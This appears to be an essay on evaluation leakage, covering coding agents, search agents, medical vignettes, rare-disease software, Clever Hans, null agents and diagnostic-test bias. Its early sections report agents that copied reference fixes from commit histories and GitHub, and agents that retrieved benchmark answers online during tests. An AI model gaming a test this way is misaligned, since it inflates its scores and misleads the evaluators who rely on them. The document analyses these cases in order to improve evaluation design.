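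Benchmark makers disagree on how much commit history to delete. The *Claw-SWE-Bench* cleanup removes only the history after the task's starting point. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a stricter setup that replaces the whole history with a single commit. In a trial run with the history intact, an agent repairing bluemonday, a library that strips dangerous code from web pages, searched the history for an issue number, found a fix and followed it almost line for line. The bug was a regression, an old fault that had returned, and for such bugs even commits from before the starting point may contain the answer. But a real maintainer would have those earlier commits, so deleting them makes the task harder than the work it is meant to represent.

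*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) leaves the history in place and bans the commands that display it, along with web access. Where the ban can't be enforced in advance, an otherwise successful run counts as a failure if the agent used one of those commands. The rule is simple to apply, but it also fails an agent that looked at the history and found nothing useful.

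### Closing every route

The most thorough repair so far is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* by Dan, Da and colleagues (2026). They reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and kept 642. They also removed the fixes from the version histories and cut off the agents' network access except for the connection to the model.

Some instructions also leaked the fix. SWE-Bench Pro adds human-written requirements to each issue, and overlong requirements often transcribed the reference fix. Engineers rewrote 18 leaky tasks and discarded four. Their rule was that an instruction must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference fix achieves it. One original instruction, for example, told the agent which block of code to change in a decryption function. The new version states only which error the function's user should get. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor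 the fix, then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

Even with that rule, it can be hard to tell a leak from a clear specification. The engineers rejected complaints about solution leakage more often than any other type.

A frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked its network access to GitHub, it still solved 237 of them. Subtracting every leaked success, as the 2024 audit did, would have removed all 351 from the model's score, although it seems to have needed the leak for only 114. A few of those 114 may be chance differences between runs. GPT-4 was a much weaker model and probably needed the leak for a larger share of its leaked successes, so the 2024 scores can't be corrected by the same proportion.

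Frontier agents can now score well without these leaks. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the V2 tasks with network access blocked and the later commits removed. Neither measure removes what a model memorised in training, so a high score on V2 could still be partly due to contamination.

### Search agents that find the answer key

Agents that search the web can also find the answers to ordinary question-and-answer tests. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked at three popular benchmarks and found that, for about 3% of questions, agents came across the question and its answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When they blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Despite the name, search-time contamination is a form of input leakage, because the agent gets the answer during the test and not in training.

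Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical benchmarks and separated three degrees of exposure. An agent's search results may only point to a site that hosts test questions. The agent may open a page that contains the question's wording or source but no answer. Or it may open a page with both the question and the answer. Only the last consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Its accuracy was 19% at the step where it found an answer and 79% at the next step. Part of that jump is artificial, because Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet offered an answer.

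The effect on the final score was much smaller. Leaving out the 507 questions lowers the agent's accuracy on MedMCQA from 87% to about 85%. Wang and colleagues estimate that the agent's score on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, was inflated by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no search result pointed to a site with test questions. But the agent retrieved the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can't have added more than about two points. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

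Finding the answer online also raises a score less if the agent already knows it. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which draws on American medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

Another agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers, instead of the open web. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose makers wrote the questions from papers in PubMed. Curated sources can leak answers as badly as the open web if the test cases came from those sources.

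### Rare-disease software and the patient's own case report

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, measured how much this kind of overlap matters for software that compares a patient's signs and symptoms with profiles of rare diseases and ranks the diseases by how well they match. The profiles come from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a public catalogue in which every entry cites its sources, often published case reports.

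Researchers also make test cases from case reports. Suppose a report describes a child with a rare disorder who has seizures and unusually broad thumbs, and a benchmark uses those two features as the test patient's symptoms. HPO's curators later read the same report and add both features to the disorder's profile. From then on, the software is partly matching the child with a description of the same child.

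Ahmed and colleagues followed 6,503 published cases through six releases of HPO, from October 2021 to June 2026. For 3,288 of these cases, they could identify the release that first cited the patient's report. They set aside a random quarter of the publications for the final analysis, which gave 991 cases from 154 publications.

They scored each case by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the correct disease in the list. The correct disease scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second, 0.1 in tenth, and 0 if it is missing from the list. They averaged the scores within each publication and then across publications, so that a paper describing many patients would not dominate the average.

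The design was two by two. They ran every case on the last HPO release before the report appeared in it and on the first release that cited it. On each release, they ran it once with all the evidence and once after deleting every entry that cited the report. The patient's list of symptoms never changed. For the main ranker, which gives more credit when a patient and a disease share a feature that few other diseases have, the average scores were:

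| | Before HPO cited the report | After |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Report's evidence removed | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The effect of the report is a difference in differences. Write *S* for the score with all the evidence and *R* for the score with the report's evidence removed, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

Δ = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) − (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

The first bracket is how much the score rose once the report was in HPO, and the second is how much it would have changed over the same period without the report. The averages give (0.84 − 0.26) − (0.05 − 0.26) = 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.84. The report's evidence helped in 974 of the 991 cases, made no difference in 17 and hurt in none.

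Ahmed and colleagues offer two reasons why removing the report gives 0.05 and not the original 0.26. The first is that between the releases, competing diseases had gained entries in HPO and the weights of the symptoms had shifted. The second is that the deletion was strict. If another paper had already established that the disorder causes seizures, and the curators then added the child's report as a second citation, the deletion still removed seizures from the profile. The disease could therefore end up with less evidence than it had before the curators added the report.

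The strict deletion probably matters more. Over the same period, scores for cases whose reports HPO did not take up changed by only 0.002, so other changes to the catalogue did little to lower them. When Ahmed and colleagues deleted only the entries with no other source, the effect was 0.37 instead of 0.79, although that analysis covered a smaller set of 868 cases.

The choice of deletion rule directly affects the headline figure. Before HPO cited the report, there was nothing to delete, so *S*₀ and *R*₀ are equal and cancel out of the formula. This leaves 0.84 − 0.05, a comparison within one release that depends entirely on what the deletion removes. The rise from 0.26 to 0.84 is still very large, and it is a more cautious estimate of what the report added.

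The control experiments rule out several other explanations for that rise. The other cases changed by only 0.002, so general growth of HPO can't explain it. Deleting only the report's evidence about the correct disease reproduced the full effect, while deleting its evidence about competing diseases made almost no difference (0.001). Longer profiles don't explain the rise either, because real additions beat invented ones matched for number, specificity and organ system by 0.77. The effect persisted when the researchers held the list of diseases and the hierarchy of symptoms fixed, removed duplicate cases or left out the largest batch of new reports. It also appeared in two other rankers, at 0.43 and 0.80.

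Ahmed and colleagues chose cases where they could see that the report had entered HPO, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is in other benchmarks. It also doesn't show that the software is useless without the report. But new patients have no case report in the catalogue, so 0.26 is a much better guide than 0.84 to how the software would perform for them.

### Case descriptions written with the diagnosis in mind

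A medical test case, or vignette, can give away the diagnosis without naming it. The doctors who write vignettes usually know the diagnosis and select the facts accordingly. For example, they leave out an unrelated sore knee but mention the recent trip abroad that explains the fever, whereas in a clinic somebody would have had to ask about travel.

Benchmark makers check for the crude version of this leak, in which the case description states the diagnosis. *VeriDx* (2026) uses a language model to find phrases in the patient's initial presentation that directly state the confirmed diagnosis, and deletes them. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reproduces a similar filter from the DiagGym system, which rejects a case summary only if it states the diagnosis outright. Neither filter changes which other facts were selected for the case.

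To find out how much the selection helps, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. In one condition, a model received the whole case at once: the history, the examination and every test result, without the diagnosis. In the other, it started from one sentence with the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request tests. The patient answered only what the model asked. The researchers also gave every model the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, with its final diagnosis removed. The percentages include partially correct diagnoses:

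| | Whole case | Own consultation | GLM's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

Every model scored between 24.8 and 36.5 points lower when it had to gather the facts itself than when it was given the whole case. The weakest models roughly doubled their scores when they could read a better interviewer's transcript, so poor questioning accounted for much of their loss. Even with the transcript, all of them scored well below their results on the whole case.

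These losses reflect more than hindsight, because the whole case contains more information than the consultation, including test results that may settle the diagnosis by themselves. The consultation also leaks the real doctors' judgement, because a model can get results only for tests they ordered and is otherwise told that the test is unavailable. For example, learning that a lung biopsy exists reveals that somebody suspected the lungs.

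The size of the loss also depends on the cases and the simulated patient. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 MedQA questions and found that accuracy in an ordinary conversation stayed within 6 points of accuracy on the written vignette. It fell sharply only when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. MedQA is multiple choice, and a model can use the possible answers to decide what to ask about, which may be why the loss in ordinary conversation was so small. *AutoMedic* (2025) compared the two formats on six sets of medical questions and did find a general drop in accuracy in conversation, which was steep for two of its models.

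Wording can change a model's score even when the facts stay the same. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA vignettes in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money and work troubles and the other by family and tradition. Twelve fairly small open models averaged 63.5% on the clinical version, 54.6% on the first patient's version and 53.1% on the second. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinical text had "no hallucinations", while the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits". Most of the models diagnosed the patient's version as Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations.

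The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often added details, so voice may not be the only cause of the gap. But the gap did not vary with length or the amount of added clinical detail, and it was still 6.8 points for 84 retellings that happened to include the original vignette in full. The gap halved when the models first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette, without knowing the diagnosis, and then answered from the rewrite. A writer without hindsight can therefore provide about half of the benefit of clinical wording, so a vignette's advantage shouldn't all be attributed to leakage.

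Tests with real patients are scarce. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of studies on whether people can judge how urgently they need care, found four that tested language models. None let patients enter their own symptoms, and three used fictitious vignettes. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* instead used unaltered messages from people who had described their symptoms and asked whether to see a doctor. Because these people didn't have a diagnosis, they couldn't slant the facts towards one, but somebody else had to supply the right answers.

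## When a judgement in the input makes a score misleading

A doctor's order in a chart or a developer's fix in a version history doesn't automatically spoil an evaluation. The coding agent that lost access to GitHub still solved two thirds of the tasks whose fixes it had copied, and some systems will always have an expert's opinion to work from. The case for calling a score misleading has four steps:

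1. The system's input contains the overseer's conclusion, or a trace of it.
2. The system's score depends on that conclusion.
3. The claim that people draw from the score is about situations where the conclusion is absent.
4. So the score overstates the competence claimed.

Some arithmetic shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a share *q* of the test cases contain the overseer's conclusion. The system gets a fraction *a* of these cases right, and would get only *b* right without the conclusion. If the remaining cases are equally hard, its measured accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Where nobody has reached a conclusion yet, its accuracy is *b*, so the score is too high by

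*q*(*a* − *b*)

With *q* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, the system scores 82%, which is 32 percentage points too high. The error is zero if the conclusion is never in the input (*q* = 0), if the system does just as well without it (*a* = *b*), or if the system will have the conclusion as often in use as it did in the test.

### Does the input contain a judgement?

When a coding agent opens the commit that fixed the bug, its input clearly contains someone's judgement. This is harder to establish with medical records, because they record actions, which can have causes other than a doctor's judgement. For example, a hospital's protocol might require blood cultures for everyone with a high fever. The order then reflects the fever rather than a doctor's opinion.

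In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) work out when an order reveals a doctor's judgement to a model. They assume that the disease affects the order only through the doctor's worry, and they compare patients who look the same in the rest of the record. The difference in order rates between patients with and without the disease then equals the difference in how often doctors worry about the two groups, multiplied by the difference in how often doctors place the order when worried and when not. Suppose doctors worry about 70% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, and order a culture for 90% of the patients they worry about and 20% of the rest. Cultures are then 42 percentage points more common in sepsis patients (0.6 × 0.7). If the hospital takes cultures from everyone, the second difference is zero and the order gives the model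 no information.

An evaluator can't tell from the data alone whether a test order came from a doctor's judgement. Yang and colleagues imagine two mechanisms. In one, doctors worry about exactly the patients who are deteriorating and order a test for each of them. In the other, a routine process triggers the test for the same patients, and the doctors' worries are unrelated to it. Both mechanisms produce the same records and predictions, so an evaluator would need more information to tell them apart, such as the reason for each order or a time-stamped note of concern.

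This objection limits what we can conclude about the source of a score. It is a weaker defence of the score itself, because a model that relies on an order will perform poorly where the order is missing, whether a doctor or a protocol would have placed it.

### Removing the judgement, or replacing it with a false one

Evaluators can test the second step, dependence, by removing the judgement and running the system again. The rare-disease software, for example, lost most of its score without the patient's own case report.

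A drop in score after the judgement is deleted can exaggerate how much the model depends on it. The deletion may also remove legitimate evidence, and a model trained with an input may perform poorly without it even if a retrained model would do well. The absence of a drop doesn't prove that the score is independent of the judgement, either. A worried doctor may order a lactate test and also have the nurses check the patient's blood pressure every fifteen minutes. If the evaluator deletes the order, the model can still detect the doctor's worry from the extra readings. Yang and colleagues warn that a single ablation (a rerun with one component removed) can't establish how much the judgement contributed.

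A system that checks and one that copies get the same score as long as the judgement in the input is right, but inserting a false judgement distinguishes them. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) did this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards. A newer RFC sometimes replaces an older one, and four LLM judges had to spot answers that cited a replaced document. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, with any sentence that stated the replacement removed. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

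With a correct record, the judges caught all or nearly all of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record, with no language model, would have caught all 48. The investigators then deleted half of the links, so that the record wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. On those 24, the judges caught:

| Judge | From the texts alone | With the wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
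| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges clearly depended on the record, but that doesn't show that they couldn't work without it. Gemini caught almost every outdated citation when it had only the texts. A test that includes a false judgement should therefore also be run with no judgement. Otherwise, a system that defers to the judgement will look as if it can't do the task.

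Some deference is reasonable, since an official record is usually better evidence than a comparison of two abstracts. How much the judges deferred also depended on how the record was presented. When Shah and colleagues labelled the same line an unverified note from an automated tagger, or warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the cases that the line had made it miss. The judges also resumed wrongly flagging documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Shah and colleagues cite another study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so judges that depend on one kind of signal may not depend on another.

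### Clever Hans and the ignorant questioner

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Hans seemed able to add, read and tell the date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him both "with knowledge", when the questioner knew the answer, and "without knowledge", when the questioner didn't.

In one arithmetic test, Hans's trainer, Mr. von Osten, whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them (Pfungst, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans*, 2020). Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each test knowing the answer. Pfungst's own *Clever Hans* reports that the horse got 3 of 31 right when the men didn't know the answer and 29 of 31 when they did. In a similar test with the balls of a counting frame, he got none right when the answer was unknown to the questioners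 and all eight when it was known. Across all the series, Hans was right at most 10% of the time when the questioners didn't know the answer and 90 to 100% of the time when they did.

The sums were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. Hans needed someone present who knew the answer. The test didn't show how he got the answer from that person, so Pfungst put large blinders on him. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten. When Hans reached the right number of taps, the questioner gave a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the head, and Hans stopped.

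A small lapse can ruin this kind of test. Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper was standing by and knew those four dates. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He got 24% right when he definitely couldn't see the questioner and 72% in the doubtful trials. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind, which would have raised the blind score to about 53%.

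In an AI evaluation, a tester who knows the answers can reveal the model's mistakes by asking "are you sure?" only after a wrong answer. The model can then improve its score by changing its answer whenever it gets that question. A tester who doesn't know the answers can't give this cue, but can still pass on a conclusion that is already in the file. For example, someone who has no idea what is wrong with a patient can still hand over a chart full of orders that reflect a doctor's judgement.

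### The null agent

A null agent is a program with no ability to do the task. It may submit nothing, respond at random or only repeat its instructions. An agent that repeats its instructions is useful for finding input leakage, because if it gets credit, either the instructions contain the answer or the grader is too lenient.

*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. In an early run, the script passed some of the checks too easily, so the developers tightened two checks, replaced one and dropped another. Over 100 later sessions, the script still averaged 0.184 on one of the benchmark's three levels, because a few statistical tests come out positive by chance. A similar score on that level is therefore almost no evidence that an AI agent did better than random key presses.

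A real agent can accidentally behave like a null agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes one that was supposed to summarise a book chapter but opened the file and stopped. The grader gave its empty submission full marks. The fault was in the grading, and no leak was involved. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists three conditions for a passing score to support a claim of capability: the benchmark must match the intended work, the system must not have been exposed to the solution, and the grader must reject wrong answers. If a null agent scores well, one of the last two conditions has failed, and the evaluator still has to find out which.

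There can still be a leak when a null agent scores zero, because some leaks take skill to use. A horse that tapped at random would have got few sums right, even though Hans's questioners were giving the answers away. Hans responded to movements that most onlookers never noticed, and coding agents had to search a version history. A more demanding baseline is a simple system that only exploits the suspected shortcut, such as the lookup in the RFC study or the models that used hospital charges in place of patients' physiology. The lookup catches all 48 outdated citations when the record is correct, so catching all 48 doesn't show that a judge can compare documents.

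### What the claim is about

The third step can fail even if the first two hold, since a developer can reply that nobody promised the system would work without the expert. Yang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify when clinicians will use a model before testing it, and then to test it with the information available at that stage. They distinguish four problems that tend to get mixed up:

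| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the future reaches the model | A discharge code, or a note written later | Use only what was visible at the time of the prediction |
| Clinicians' judgement reaches the model through their actions | An unplanned lactate test or a consultation | Trace where the inputs came from, and test the model before a recognition proxy |
| Clinicians' judgement shapes the outcome that the model predicts | The time of the first antibiotic, used as the time of onset | State how clinicians confirm and record the outcome |
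| Treatment changes the outcome | Deaths after early antibiotics | Use a causal study design for questions about the effects of treatment |

Yang and colleagues reserve the word "leakage" for information from the future. Using such information is an error whatever the score is used to claim, because a model in use will never have it. A doctor's order, by contrast, was already in the record when the model made its prediction, so every timestamp is correct and a check for future information will not flag it. Whether the order causes a problem depends on what people conclude from the score.

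A proposition in their appendix shows that a model can predict an event perfectly, any length of time in advance, and still raise every alert after the doctors have recognised the problem. Suppose half the patients on a ward will develop a complication. At one o'clock a doctor becomes worried about exactly those patients and orders a test for each of them. At two o'clock the model gives every patient with an order a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. The complications appear in the record at ten o'clock. The model's AUROC is 1 and its alerts come eight hours before the complications are recorded, but an hour after the doctor became worried.

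The warning time before the event is the model's lead over the doctor plus the time from the doctor's recognition to the event, which here is −1 + 9 = 8 hours. If the staff had recorded the complications at one in the morning, the same model would have appeared to give eleven hours of warning. Real doctors aren't perfect, and Yang and colleagues present this as a logical counterexample, but it is enough to show that neither a high AUROC nor a long warning time is evidence that a model recognises a problem before the doctors do.

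They match kinds of evidence to the claims each can support, roughly as follows:

| Evidence | What it supports | What a stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on recorded events | The model predicts those events under the study's conditions | A test before the recognition proxy, and a local test for any new hospital |
| Alerts that come before the recorded event | Some time passes between the two | A comparison with the recognition proxy |
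| Inputs that were all available at the time | No information came from the future | A check on which inputs came from somebody's judgement |
| Accurate predictions before a recognition proxy | The model can predict the outcome before that proxy, though perhaps not before the first worry | Repeats with other proxies |

The most ambitious claim is that a model notices that a patient is getting worse before the staff do. To test this, Yang and colleagues want an independent judgement of when the change first became recognisable. After pancreatic surgery, for example, reviewers might see only the drain fluid and lab results available by 06:00 on the third day, and decide whether the patient had departed from the expected recovery without knowing what happened next. Suppose they say no at 06:00 and yes at noon, and the first relevant order, the proxy for when staff noticed, comes at 18:00. An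 alert at 15:00 would then count as recognition three hours ahead of the proxy. One at 05:00 would be a forecast, and one at 09:00 would be unclear.

Yang and colleagues analysed no data, so their paper doesn't show how often a model would pass or how much the reviewers' time would cost. Their principle is still sound, and its simpler requirements are practical. The sepsis studies, for example, had already tested models on predictions made before a proxy for clinicians' recognition of sepsis.

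### From dependence to overstatement

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth doesn't strictly follow, because a judgement in the input raises the score only if it is usually right. In the RFC study, every judge did worse with the wrong record than it could from the texts alone, so an evaluation that included that record would have understated the judges' ability.

The new cases may also differ from the old ones in other ways, as the early predictions did in the sepsis studies. Yang and colleagues say that a change in performance therefore can't directly measure what the judgement contributed. Until someone tests a system without the judgement, it is safer to conclude that its score is weak evidence of how well it would do without it. Someone has to measure *b* to show that the score is too high, and by how much.

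### An assistant that always follows an expert

If hospitals will only use an assistant after a specialist has written an opinion, the input contains a judgement and the score probably depends on it. Removing the opinion would test a situation that will never arise, so the third step fails and the judgement doesn't make the score misleading.

The score may still be uninformative. If a specialist is right 85% of the time and an assistant repeats the specialist's opinion, the assistant is also right 85% of the time but contributes nothing. The fair comparison is with the specialist alone. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if a doctor's actions carry no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's judgement and the model's other inputs, the model's output adds no information to that judgement and those inputs.

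That result is less damning than it sounds because it assumes a reader who can extract all the information in the chart. Doctors can't do this, so a model that combines a long record with a colleague's opinion could help them even if it adds no information in the mathematical sense. Yang and colleagues also accept that organising or passing on an existing judgement can be valuable.

An average score also hides differences between experts. In another of Yang and colleagues' constructed examples, one group of clinicians is right 90% of the time and another 60%. A model learns from an equal mix of their cases, with the clinician's judgement as its only input. It gives a 75% chance that the patient has the condition when the clinician is concerned, and a 25% chance otherwise. Its accuracy is 90% with the stronger group and 60% with the weaker one. With the weaker group, its average squared error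 is 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50%" every time. The average score would mislead a hospital with weak specialists, which might want such an assistant most, even though an expert had always given a judgement before the model did.

The arrangement may not last either. Specialists who get used to the assistant could start writing shorter or more hesitant opinions, or wait to see its answer. The assistant would then be working without the judgement it had during the evaluation.

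### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than an ordinary paper.

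The result is certain. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on who had the ideas, so human guidance can't have inflated it.

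Alpöge's guidance matters only to a different claim, that Claude could have found the proof by itself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he set Claude to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered it to the right analogous situation. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline Mowshowitz summarises runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result from OpenAI, so the work also drew on another laboratory's mathematics.

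In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have solved the problem alone. He points out that Alpöge shaped the work throughout and didn't just type in a request for a solution. This establishes the first step of the argument, that a human judgement was in the input, but not the second, because Claude might have found the approach, or another one, without him.

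The case also differs from that of Clever Hans, whose questioners knew the answer and gave it away. Alpöge had no proof to give away, so in Pfungst's terms he was a questioner without knowledge. But he could supply a judgement about which direction was promising, and making that judgement may have been a large part of the difficulty.

The natural test is to remove the guidance. Researchers could give Claude only the statement of the hypothesis and a comparable amount of computing, with no internet access. They would have to use a version trained before the proof came out, because newer ones may have the proof in their training data. In further runs they could add the OpenAI result, then the simplified setting, then the analogy, to see how much help Claude needs. If Claude succeeded with the statement alone, that would show it didn't need the guidance. Failure would be weaker evidence that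 it did, since a single guided success gives no success rate to compare it with, and a run can fail through bad luck or lack of time.

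## Labels made with the AI's answer in view

In the cases so far, the overseer's judgement reached the system being evaluated. The system's answer can also influence the labels, if the people who write them see it first. The system may then get credit for matching a label that its own answer helped to produce.

### Incorporation bias and review bias

Incorporation bias occurs when the index test's result helps determine the reference standard's result. Review bias can also affect the reference standard, but it arises because the person applying the standard knows the index test's result. For example, a pathologist who reads a biopsy after hearing that the scan was positive is open to review bias. If the study defines the disease as "a positive biopsy or a positive scan", an evaluation of the scan has incorporation bias even if the pathologist doesn't know the scan result.

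The two biases need different remedies. Hiding the scan from the pathologist removes the review bias, but if the definition of the disease includes the scan, the investigators have to change the definition. Catalog of Bias gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Some studies of its accuracy used the PSA result as one of the criteria for cancer, when they should have left it out.

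Incorporation can occur even when blinding is perfect. *Comparison of Troponin in a Prehospital Blood Sample and Risk Scores* (Delgado Benito, Ramos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) covered 333 patients with chest pain whose blood was taken by ambulance crews and tested for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A laboratory analysed the samples only later, so nobody who treated or diagnosed the patients could have known the results. The investigator who settled 41 ambiguous diagnoses didn't know them either. But doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from troponin in hospital blood samples, and the study classified 157 patients as not having had one, without further review, because their hospital troponin was below the limit. The ambulance test was therefore partly predicting a later measurement of the same protein.

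Its AUROC was 0.916 for a heart attack, death or an unplanned procedure to reopen an artery within 30 days. It's hard to tell how much of that comes from incorporation. The first hospital troponin result, which doctors could use in the diagnosis, had an AUROC of only 0.821, so a test that helps define the outcome doesn't necessarily score best.

Machine-learning models can have the same problem. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* describes a model that uses troponin levels. The two cardiologists who supplied the diagnoses could see all the clinical data, and their criteria required a high troponin level that rose or fell. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* is a protocol for reviewing a risk score that also includes troponin. It notes that this kind of overlap can inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

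### Reference standards that rest on a professional's decision

The line between the two biases is less clear when the reference standard is a person's decision. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of children with shunts, tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The investigators tested how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked or broken shunt, and they counted a shunt as faulty if a neurosurgeon decided to operate on it. The surgeons almost certainly looked at the scans before deciding. Because they were supposed to, this is incorporation bias, even though no written rule said how much weight to give the scans.

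Worster and Carpenter think the bias did little harm in this case. The investigators had concluded that the scans performed poorly, and since the bias tends to make a test look better than it is, the scans were probably even worse than reported. Likewise, when an AI model is scored against labels from people who had seen its answers, a bad score is believable but a good one is not.

Kane (2013), in *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, found both biases in research that American courts rely on. Specially trained police officers examine a suspected driver and name the class of drug involved. In two of the three studies, a laboratory then tested the driver's blood or urine. These tests can show that a drug was present, but not that it impaired the driver. The studies judged impairment by the roadside sobriety test, which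 was also part of the police evaluation they were meant to validate. Both the evaluation and the standard used to check it could therefore count a clumsy driver with traces of last week's cannabis as impaired.

One of the studies also scored the officers' opinions with knowledge of the laboratory results. It counted a whole opinion as a success even if the officer named one drug correctly, named another wrongly and missed a third. On this count, the laboratory results supported 83.5% of the officers' decisions, but the officers had correctly predicted the findings for only 43% of the suspects. Kane classes this as review bias. Someone who grades a chatbot's free-text answers has the same latitude if they decide what counts as correct only after reading the answer.

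### A worked example

Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 cases, of which 200 are truly positive. It has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. Graders who work without seeing its answers get every label right:

| Independent labels | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| System does not flag | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

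Now suppose the graders see the system's answer first, and adopt it in 30% of the cases where they would have disagreed. They would have disagreed about the 60 positives it missed and the 160 false alarms. So they relabel 18 of the missed cases as negative and 48 of the false alarms as positive:

| Labels after seeing the answer | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 188 | 112 | 300 |
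| System does not flag | 42 | 658 | 700 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The apparent sensitivity is 188 of 230, or 0.82, and the apparent specificity is 658 of 770, or 0.85. The system still flags the same 300 cases. Only the labels have changed, and 66 of them are now wrong.

If the graders adopt the answer in a share *d* of their disagreements, the two figures are

sensitivity = (140 + 160*d*) / (200 + 100*d*)

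specificity = (640 + 60*d*) / (800 − 100*d*)

Both figures rise steadily with *d* and reach 1 when the graders always adopt the AI's answer. Each adopted answer turns an apparent error into an apparent success, so deference alone can't lower either figure.

Apparent accuracy can fall if the graders distrust the system. Suppose they wrongly overturn 10% of its correct answers but are otherwise right. They relabel 14 true positives as negative and 64 true negatives as positive. Apparent sensitivity drops to 126 of 250, or 0.50, and apparent specificity to 576 of 750, or 0.77.

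Deference can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a second system has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.85, both higher than the first system's, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's. Against the labels in the second table, its expected sensitivity is only 0.66 and its expected specificity is 0.83, both lower than the first system's scores against the same labels.

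### Correcting a model's suggested labels

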